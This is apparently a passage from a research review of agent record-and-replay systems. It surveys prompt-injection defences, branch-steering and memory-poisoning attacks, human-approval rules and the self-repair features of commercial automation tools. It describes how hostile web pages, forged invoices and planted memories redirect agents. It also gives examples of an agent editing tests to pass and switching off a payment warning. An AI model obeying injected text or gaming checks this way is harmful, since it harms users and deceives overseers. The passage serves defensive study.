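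| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the benefit went to two older models. The newer ones resisted nearly every attack unaided, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's score of zero. The benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance. In large-scale tests, attackers who adapt their text to the model have had some success against every frontier model.

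The few attacks that got past CaMeL all succeeded when one agent passed work to another. The first agent kept a hostile web page's text from its own planner but copied it into a message to a second agent, whose planner treated the message as a user's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending such text through a separate channel that planners can't read, and no attack succeeded after that. A compiled workflow would have the same gap if it pasted a tool's output into a request to another agent.

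Fixing the plan in advance makes agents less capable. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss with an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL also used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median task. A recording would avoid most of those extra tokens, because the model would not have to write the plan again for each run.

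The loss is smaller when the next step doesn't depend on what strangers have written. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that hides untrusted text from its planner. On simple website tasks, such as posting a comment or upvoting a post, it blocked every attack and usually completed more tasks than an undefended agent, which the injected instructions often confused. With o3-mini on a copy of Reddit, its success rate was 58.3%, compared with 25.0% for the undefended agent. Such tasks are also the easiest to replay, so fixed steps may protect the agent while giving up little.

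### The right steps with hostile values

In the example of John Doe's schedule, a hostile calendar entry can change the email's contents but not its recipient. Recordings have the same weakness wherever a parameter takes its value from an earlier result. LOOP's weather report copies the conditions from the weather service into a message to the family, so anyone who tampers with the service can put their own text in that message. A recording that reads the account number from a supplier's latest invoice and then pays that account is more dangerous, because a forged invoice would send the money to a thief without changing any of the recorded steps.

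The damage an attacker can do depends on how much the parameter can hold. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects invoices by having a separate model examine each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can at most get a hostile file wrongly included. DECIDE nodes in typed workflows give similar protection because they accept only answers from a declared list, whereas a GENERATE node can pass on any text an attacker gets the model to write.

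An attacker can also exploit a plan's branches. A planner that can't see the screen has to include branches for the many screens that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that plans for desktop tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for tasks with well-defined tools. The paper's system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when it had five attempts at each task, but only 28% on the first attempt. It was also vulnerable to what the paper calls branch steering, in which a hostile page leads the agent down a branch that the plan already contains. For example, if a plan includes closing a cookie notice when one appears, an advertisement that imitates the notice could trick the agent into clicking it. PreAct's recordings can also contain optional steps of this kind.

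Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, measured how much a fixed plan helps against branch steering. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against an agent with a fixed branching plan. They then built COBRA, which adds limits on what each branch may do. Before the agent sees any page, a model lists the sites each branch may contact and, for sites with documented operations, the operations and values it may use. Software enforces the list on outgoing web requests and tool calls rather than on clicks, because a click could do anything from opening a tab to confirming a transfer. None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the earlier system's success on tasks without an attack.

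They designed that benchmark around COBRA's protections, so results on outside benchmarks are more informative. Across four of those, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. In 13 of the 23 it missed, a compromised server received the correct call and did something harmful with it, which no check on the call could detect. COBRA also can't enforce a price limit when a shop's checkout request contains only item numbers. The limits can also be wrong, because a model writes them. Zingrillo and colleagues examined 30 sets of limits by hand and found 28 correct, one too strict and one that allowed an unauthorised operation.

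COBRA also lowers task completion in ordinary use. Sonnet 5 completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks with it and 51.0% as an ordinary agent. Past recordings might reduce this loss by showing a planner which screens to expect, and they could supply the list of usual sites and recipients. But if an attacker had influenced a recorded run, limits based on that run would permit the attack.

### Harm that replay preserves

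Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice, and the system replays that run every month. No attacker is needed for it to go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Example | Why the replay carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The system recorded a harmful step as a success | The agent switched off the warning about duplicate payments to get the first payment through | The supplier received the money, so the run looked successful |
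| A correct step gets the wrong parameter | The invoice number ends up in the amount field | The form accepts any number |
| The recording treats one permission as permanent | The user approved $400 in March, and the replay presses "Confirm" for $4,000 in April | The recording contains the click but not the question the user was answering |
| The recording doesn't suit the situation | The supplier sends a credit note, which means it owes the user money, and the replay pays the amount shown | The document has the same layout as an invoice |

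The third case is a particular risk for systems that record clicks, because a click that gives consent looks like any other. COBRA makes permissions temporary by replacing those of one branch when the program enters another, and by accepting a value supplied by the user for one request only. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the first rule, all ten attacks that relied on leftover permissions succeeded, compared with none when the rule was on. A replay system could similarly record that it must ask the user, without recording the user's answer.

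A run can also look successful because the agent cheated. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. If the system records that run, every replay will edit the tests too.

Checking only the result before storing a recording can make cheating more common among the stored recordings than among the original runs. Suppose that, of 100 runs, 80 succeed honestly, 16 fail and four succeed by cheating. The check removes the 16 failures and keeps all four cheats, so cheats rise from 4% of the runs to nearly 5% of the stored recordings. Catching them requires checking how the agent got the result.

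### Stored experience as a target

An ordinary injection has to mislead the agent each time, but if its content gets into the agent's memory, it can influence later tasks long after the hostile page is gone. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing the false claim that the user prefers to forward invoices to a certain address. An agent without a memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with a memory might save the preference and leak every later invoice too.

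Their benchmark of 155 task sequences places hostile text in a single tool result, after which the agent carries on with ordinary tasks. The researchers tested five memory systems, and all were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to a particular memory system raised the success of the attacks by about 2% to 31%. The benchmark also tracks how a planted entry spreads when an agent acts on it and saves a new record of what it did.

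High accuracy on ordinary tasks does not show that an agent can resist planted memories. The ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) were 91% to 97% accurate without planted memories, but planted memories moved 55% to 67% of their responses towards what the attacker wanted. Memories planted through tools or other agents had this effect more often than those planted through user input.

Planted memories are most effective on tasks close to their subject. In the agent tasks of *Hidden in Memory* (2026), they were retrieved in 94% to 98% of closely related cases but only 13% to 18% of distant ones. Once retrieved for a related task, they affected behaviour 60% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1. From planting to action, attacks succeeded in 3% to 66% of related cases and at most 5% of distant ones. These figures come from tests, and real systems may be harder to attack. *Memory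 Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes this point about an earlier attack that reportedly planted its entries over 95% of the time, mostly under idealised conditions.

*MemoryGraft* (2025) comes closest to an attack on recordings. It plants false records of successful runs, which the agent retrieves for similar tasks and imitates until someone removes them. A model may disregard a bad record, as Claude did in 40% of the related cases above, but pure replay would carry out every one. However, a system like LOOP stores only calls that an agent really made, so hostile text could enter a recording only if the agent first acted on it. A person can also inspect a short list of calls more easily than a large collection of notes.

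The public store of experiences that Feng and colleagues propose would increase the possible harm, because one harmful recording could affect everyone who downloaded it. The *MemPoison* result for entries from other agents is a reason to trust such downloads less than a user's own recordings.

The simplest defence is to store and reuse less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, and that existing defences against prompt injection cover only part of the problem. Filtering entries as they arrive is of limited help because, according to Yang and colleagues, a filter can admit records that become harmful only in combination or when something later triggers them.

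Another defence is to track where a recording came from. Kolluri and colleagues build on systems that label data as trusted or untrusted, and count anything derived from a mixture as untrusted. By that rule, a recording made while the agent was reading strangers' emails would remain untrusted until somebody approved it. COBRA ties each approval of a tool's description to a digital fingerprint of the exact text, so any change requires a new approval. A store could do the same with downloaded recordings, to prevent a later update from slipping a harmful step into a recording the user had already reviewed.

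### The Spotify task that TraceCompiler refused

Sometimes the safest choice is to make no recording. *TraceCompiler* made none for a task in which an agent goes through a to-do list of songs and updates a Spotify playlist. The compiler had traces of three runs, with 106 calls in total, and could account for most of the calls. Thirty-six were documentation searches, which a workflow wouldn't need. The agent had searched for up to seven songs in a run, each with a different query, so the compiler kept those searches and noted that they could run in parallel. It dropped a repeated request for the list of to-do projects because nothing used the answer.

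The last step was to change the playlist. The software that exported the logs had used the same name for showing a playlist, adding a song and removing a song, and had left out which playlist and songs were involved. In all three runs the agent had read the instructions for both adding and removing. So the traces showed that the agent had used the playlist tool, but not whether it had added or removed songs. A wrong guess would have deleted songs the user wanted to keep or added songs the user wanted to get rid of. The compiler's instructions forbid it to produce a program when the traces leave an irreversible step undetermined, so it reported the ambiguity and stopped.

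The compiler was right to refuse, but with a better log it wouldn't have needed to. Giving similar operations one name makes traces easier to compare, but here it removed the one fact that mattered. We also can't tell from this case how reliably the compiler refuses. El Yadouni and Li didn't run it on all 56 recurring tasks in their data, so it isn't known how many it would decline or how often it would compile something it shouldn't.

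Their Venmo workflow shows how a risky choice can avoid human approval. The design requires a person's approval when an irreversible step needs a value whose source the compiler can't classify. But "a model decides" is a permitted class, and the choice of where to look up the recipient fell into it. That choice therefore required no approval, even though a model would help determine who receives a request for money. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge this and recommend stronger approval rules for real use.

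### When a person should confirm a step

Asking the user before every step isn't the answer, because people who see too many requests stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Suppose a step is wrong with probability q and would then do harm h, the user would notice with probability d, and each interruption costs c. Asking is worthwhile when

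q × d × h > c

Suppose an agent can ask the user to confirm a $500 payment. The interruption costs $1 of the user's time, and the user catches nine errors in ten. If the payment goes to the usual account and is wrong once in a thousand times, asking saves $0.45 on average, so it isn't worth it. If the account is new and the chance of error is 2%, asking saves $9 on average, so it is. Each needless question also tends to make the user less likely to catch errors in the payments that do need checking.

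A person should confirm an irreversible step when an important detail, such as the recipient or the amount, differs from what they approved before, or when a value comes from an untrusted source. They need to see the values for this run, because someone who reviewed the recording beforehand could check that the steps are in a sensible order but wouldn't know that April's invoice is ten times larger than March's.

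Tracking where data came from can reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval. Kolluri and colleagues tested this with o3-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with possible injections. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed. Asking only when untrusted data might have influenced the action cut this to 32.4, and also hiding such data from the planner cut it to 18.8, with about the same share of tasks completed. The user can sometimes approve the data instead of the actions. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, approving the email once replaces ten separate approvals.

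These counts are calculated as if the user always stops an attack, so they don't measure what a tired person would do. Kolluri and colleagues also limit their claim to attacks. A model can still misunderstand an honest request and choose the wrong action, and tracking untrusted data won't reveal the mistake.

The system can also ask for a missing fact before it starts. When told to send an order to the saved delivery address, COBRA asked the user for the address, because someone could have altered the saved one. It asked in 20 of 22 cases where a required value was missing, and in none of the 11 where the request was complete. In another test, it finished 10 of 11 tasks once the user had supplied the value. But when the user told it to go ahead with the saved record, it stopped every time, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished. A recording could reduce such questions by keeping an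 address that the user had typed in, as long as the user still had to approve each new order.

### What replay studies measure

Studies of replay mostly measure task success, cost, speed and consistency. Among the evaluations of LOOP, AgentRR, MobiMem, PreAct, FlashScript, TraceCompiler, DeltaReplay and García-Carrasco and colleagues' typed workflows, only DeltaReplay's appears to count harmful actions directly. That count, given earlier, relies on one model's judgment of 150 steps, which are too few to show which approach is safer.

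Success rates are a poor measure of safety because they don't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. TraceCompiler's Venmo workflow failed six of seven checks in the case where it safely stopped, and a workflow that had asked a stranger for money might have scored just as badly. The prompt injection benchmarks count unsafe actions, but the fixed plans they test are created for each request rather than reused from earlier runs.

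A direct test would have agents do the same tasks by replay and by fresh reasoning, with details changed or hostile text added after the recording. It would count unauthorised actions in every run, including failed ones. It would also need a larger sample than DeltaReplay's. If 4% of replayed steps and 12% of fresh ones were harmful, roughly the rates in that sample, researchers would need about 180 steps of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

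## What systems in use do when a recorded step fails

Several companies offer tools that replay recorded actions, mostly on websites and in office software. Interfaces change, so each tool needs a rule for what to do when a recorded step no longer works. The tool can stop, or let a model find another way to do the step and perhaps save the new method for next time. Developers explain these rules in their documentation but rarely include tests of how well they work.

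### Workflow Use and the broken step

Browser Use, a company whose agent operates websites, released an open-source tool called Workflow Use in May 2025. Gregor and Magnus wrote in *Show HN* that business customers often want to run one procedure, such as filling in a form and downloading a PDF, a huge number of times with different values. A person performs the procedure once in the browser, and a model turns the recording into a script with variables. If a step fails, the Browser Use agent carries it out. Gregor and Magnus called this repair feature "very early" at launch.

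Workflow Use can now also make a script from an agent's run by converting each action directly into a step. The developers' PyPI page, *Workflow-Use*, lists seven ways for the script to find a button or field. The script tries the exact text first, then various labels in the page's code, and finally similar text. If these fail, it falls back to AI. Accepting similar text lets the script handle small changes in wording without a model, but it could also lead to the wrong button.

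In the launch discussion, a user who had worked on similar repairs warned that if the software accepts a bad repair, the following steps fail too. The user had found it more stable to regenerate the whole recording after a step failed in two runs in a row. One of Workflow Use's developers replied that full regeneration was their goal as well.

An outside contributor has proposed saving repairs to single steps instead. *Add browser execution, recording, and LLM self-healing* (Stefz29, 2026) describes code that sends a model a screenshot and the details of the failed step, tries the model's correction, and writes it to the workflow file if it works. If the repair fails, the code restores the old file. An automated reviewer pointed out that the log would still list each repair as "pending" after the software had decided whether to keep it, so someone reading the log later couldn't tell which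 repairs had changed the workflow.

### Muscle-Mem's checks

Muscle-Mem stores an agent's tool calls. According to edunteman's *Show HN* (2025), it grew out of work on agents for old Windows programs, at businesses whose existing scripts worked in most cases.

hypermodern-dev's *Muscle Memory*, a copy of the project's documentation, shows how a developer can attach checks to each tool. One part of a check captures relevant features of the environment, and another compares them with those from the recorded run. For a tool that books meetings, the relevant feature might be whether the hour is free. The check can run before the call or after it. If Muscle-Mem finds no recording that passes, the agent does the task, and the new run joins the store.

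The developer must decide which features matter. The documentation's sample, labeled as contrived, tests only whether the recording is less than a second old. Checks are also optional, which may be why Li described Muscle-Mem as replaying actions without checking the screen. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that checking once at the start isn't enough, because the environment can change partway through a run.

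### Browser tools that store actions

Stagehand, a browser automation tool from the company Browserbase, can store single actions. A developer writes an instruction such as "click the Sign in button", a model finds the button, and the service saves its location in the page's code. Browserbase says that Stagehand reuses the action only if the instruction and the page's address and content match. If any of these differ, or if the saved location no longer leads to anything, it calls the model. Since version 4, described in Browserbase's *Configurable caching in Stagehand* (2026), developers can set how many identical results the service must get before it reuses one.

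Browserbase's *We built caching into Stagehand. Here's how it works* explains this caution: "A wrong cached click is worse than a slow click." According to the article, stored actions expire after 48 hours, and a page's meaning can change without an obvious change in its code. Because of this caution, few pages qualify. Browserbase recommends the feature only for pages that show the same content on every run, which excludes most people's calendars and inboxes.

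Version 3 can store an agent's whole run on the developer's computer, and it matches runs more loosely. It compares the instruction, the starting address and the agent's settings, according to Browserbase's *Deterministic Agent Scripts*, which recommends deleting the stored run when the site changes. An optional setting lets the tool adapt to small changes, and Mintlify describes code that updates the stored action if it succeeds at a different location. One of Browserbase's code samples handles an error by deleting the stored run and telling the agent to "Complete the checkout process" again, which could repeat the purchase if the error came after the payment.

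Browser Use's cloud service checks the output of a run instead of each step. In its *Deterministic rerun*, an agent does the task once and writes a script that later runs execute without the agent. Software then looks for empty results and error messages, and a small model judges whether the output suits the task. If either check fails, the full agent by default repeats the task and saves an updated script, but only once per run. If the updated script also fails, the user still gets its output. Repeating a task is harmless when it only collects news headlines or prices, as in the examples, but not when it submits an expense claim.

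A later Browser Use page describes a different setup. Every run starts an agent, which reuses the saved script and repairs it if the site has changed, so each run uses some tokens again.

Microsoft's Power Automate, a product for automating office software, can try to recover when a flow (a recorded or hand-built procedure) can't find a button. It gives two language models a picture of the button, the title of its window and a screenshot of the desktop. The models choose the most likely match, and the flow continues. According to Microsoft's *Self-healing (preview)*, users turn this feature on for each action separately. It runs only when an element is missing, so it can't react to a button that is still there but now does something else.

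| Tool | What it stores | What it checks | What happens on failure | What it saves afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow Use | script with variables | whether it can find the element | agent does the step | nothing described; a proposed change would save the repair |
| Muscle-Mem | tool calls | whatever the developer specifies | agent takes over | a new recording |
| Stagehand 4 | single actions | instruction, address and page content | model finds the element again | a new entry for the changed page |
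| Stagehand 3, whole runs | all the run's actions | instruction, starting address and settings | adapts the action, if the setting is on | the new location, over the old one |
| Browser Use rerun | Python script | the output, after the run | agent repeats the task | an updated script |
| Power Automate | flow | whether it can find the element | models pick the likeliest element | apparently nothing; a person adjusts the flow later |

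None of these descriptions includes asking a person before the repaired step runs.

### Speed and cost claims

The figures for speed and cost all come from the developers. The only independent measurements seem to be Li's small trials of Muscle-Mem.

Gregor and Magnus said that Workflow Use scripts ran ten times faster than the Browser Use agent and cost about 90% less. According to the package page, creating a script without a model is also 10 to 100 times faster, but the times listed there, 5 to 10 seconds compared with 20 to 40, imply a factor of two to eight. Browserbase claims the same speedup for replaying whole runs. In its example, the time drops from 25 seconds to 2.5, which is at the bottom of that range.

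Browserbase reports that reusing a single recorded action is up to about 80% faster. It measured this by running the same action twice in a row, so the page had little time to change. It also describes a customer-records lookup that fell from 41 seconds to under five, and says that if 80% of actions are reused, the model bill drops by 80%. That is true only if the reused actions would otherwise have cost as much on average as the rest.

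Browser Use lists the model cost of a successful rerun as zero, although one of its checks uses a model. On a later page, the company is more careful and tells customers to compare their own first and later runs before claiming any saving. No developer reports how often a repair picks the wrong element, which is the most important figure for safety.

### A repair that nobody notices

Suppose a recording prepares a client's invoice each month and ends by clicking "Save draft", so that a colleague can check the amount before sending it. In May, the invoicing app renames that button "Keep for later" and adds another called "Save and send". The replay can't find "Save draft", and a model picks "Save and send" because its name is the most similar.

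| Month | Button in the recording | What happens | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | "Save draft" | the app saves a draft | success |
| May | "Save draft", now missing | the model clicks "Save and send", and the tool saves the repair | success, perhaps with a note about a repair |
| June | "Save and send" | the invoice goes out unchecked | success |

A check that looks only for a saved invoice would pass every month. By June the recording matches the app, so there is no failure left to detect, and the wrong choice has become the normal procedure. Someone would find out only by opening the May log or noticing the missing drafts.

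Microsoft warns that Power Automate's repair feature "might occasionally identify an unintended UI element". The portal where users view their flows doesn't show the details of a repair. To see them, someone has to change a setting and read the log files on the machine that ran the flow. Power Automate apparently leaves the flow itself unchanged, so the models would have to choose an element again in June, which would create another log entry.

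Stagehand's threshold for identical results wouldn't prevent the mistake. If the model chose "Save and send" twice, a threshold of two would let the service reuse that action. But the next model call would still receive the developer's original instruction, "Save draft". The stored action would also expire after 48 hours, long before the next monthly invoice.

### Stopping, or repairing and reviewing later

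If the tool had stopped in May, the invoice would have stayed with the user, who could have seen the new buttons and chosen the right one. But stopping an overnight job of 300 invoices would leave them all unfinished until morning. Stopping can also leave a task half done. For example, a meeting might be in the calendar when nobody has told Priya about it.

Some tools let the developer choose what happens when a recorded step fails. Bernstein has one mode that reports an error when a recorded action is missing and another that calls the model and stores the result. HyperAgent, from Hyperbrowser, retries the recorded location and then uses a model to find the element. If the step still fails, the replay stops by default.

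Whether to stop depends partly on how long a bad repair would last. Suppose a repair is wrong with probability w, each wrong run does harm h, and m runs take place before anyone notices. If waiting for a person costs D, repairing without asking is better on average when

w × m × h < D

For example, a repair might have a 5% chance of being wrong, an unchecked invoice might cause $200 of harm, and waiting might cost $15. If someone reviews the repair before the next run, m is 1 and the expected harm is $10, so repairing is better than waiting. If the tool saves the repair and nobody notices for three months, m is 3 and the expected harm is $30, so stopping is better.

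Several products now ask a person to approve a repair before it becomes permanent. With Anchor Browser, an agent completes the broken step during the run, and the software then drafts the new version for the user to review. Browserbase describes a set-up in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inspects the changed site and proposes corrected locations in a pull request, which a developer can read before accepting. An earlier Microsoft design also required the user to confirm a repair before saving it. Microsoft's *Power Automate* (2026) announces a repair agent, in public preview since July, that tests a flow during debugging and suggests fixes for the flow's maker to apply.

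Reviewing a draft after the run protects only later runs. With Anchor's method, the client would already have received the May invoice by the time the user saw the draft. For a step that can't be undone, the tool would have to stop before clicking.

### Teaching an agent by recording a task

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft let users teach an agent by demonstrating a task. Their products save the demonstration mainly as instructions, which a model uses as guidance.

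OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes a Mac feature of Codex, the company's agent app. Codex observes the user's actions and window contents, then drafts a skill that explains when to use the procedure, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. Codex treats the skill as "reusable context" and may complete the task with different tools from those in the demonstration. In AgentRR's terms, the skill is a high-level experience.

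Anthropic released its version in July 2026, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026). Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* explains that Claude receives up to about ten minutes of screen video, clicks, typing and speech, and proposes a skill. Anthropic keeps screenshots but not the video or audio. It encourages users to talk as they work, because the screen alone doesn't show why they skip a step or choose one option over another. In the invoice example, the user could say that a colleague has to check the amount first. If the model later found "Save draft" missing, it would have a reason to avoid "Save and send" that a recorded click doesn't provide.

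An older Anthropic feature, added in December 2025, records steps in the Chrome browser and saves them as a shortcut (Anthropic, *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, 2025). It is now available only in the "classic" version of the extension's side panel (Anthropic, *Get started with Claude in Chrome*). The newer panel uses skills.

Microsoft's Skill Recorder also captures a session on the screen. According to CodeKK's *skill-recorder*, a model reconstructs the user's intention and an ordered list of steps, then builds a skill or an automation for one of Microsoft's agents. Cloud Wars adds that an automation can run on a schedule or in response to a trigger. Ismail (2026), in *Turn your best AI prompts into one-click tools in Chrome*, introduces Google's Skills in Chrome, which saves a written prompt and involves no demonstration. Replay without a model is less common in consumer products, although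 MobiMem's developers report that a flagship smartphone uses it.

A renamed button doesn't stop a model that is following a skill, because the model looks for a suitable button on every run, though it can still choose the wrong one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a system that automatically rewrites a skill after a step fails. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* describes its skills as inspectable and editable. When a new recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes, and the user decides whether to apply them.
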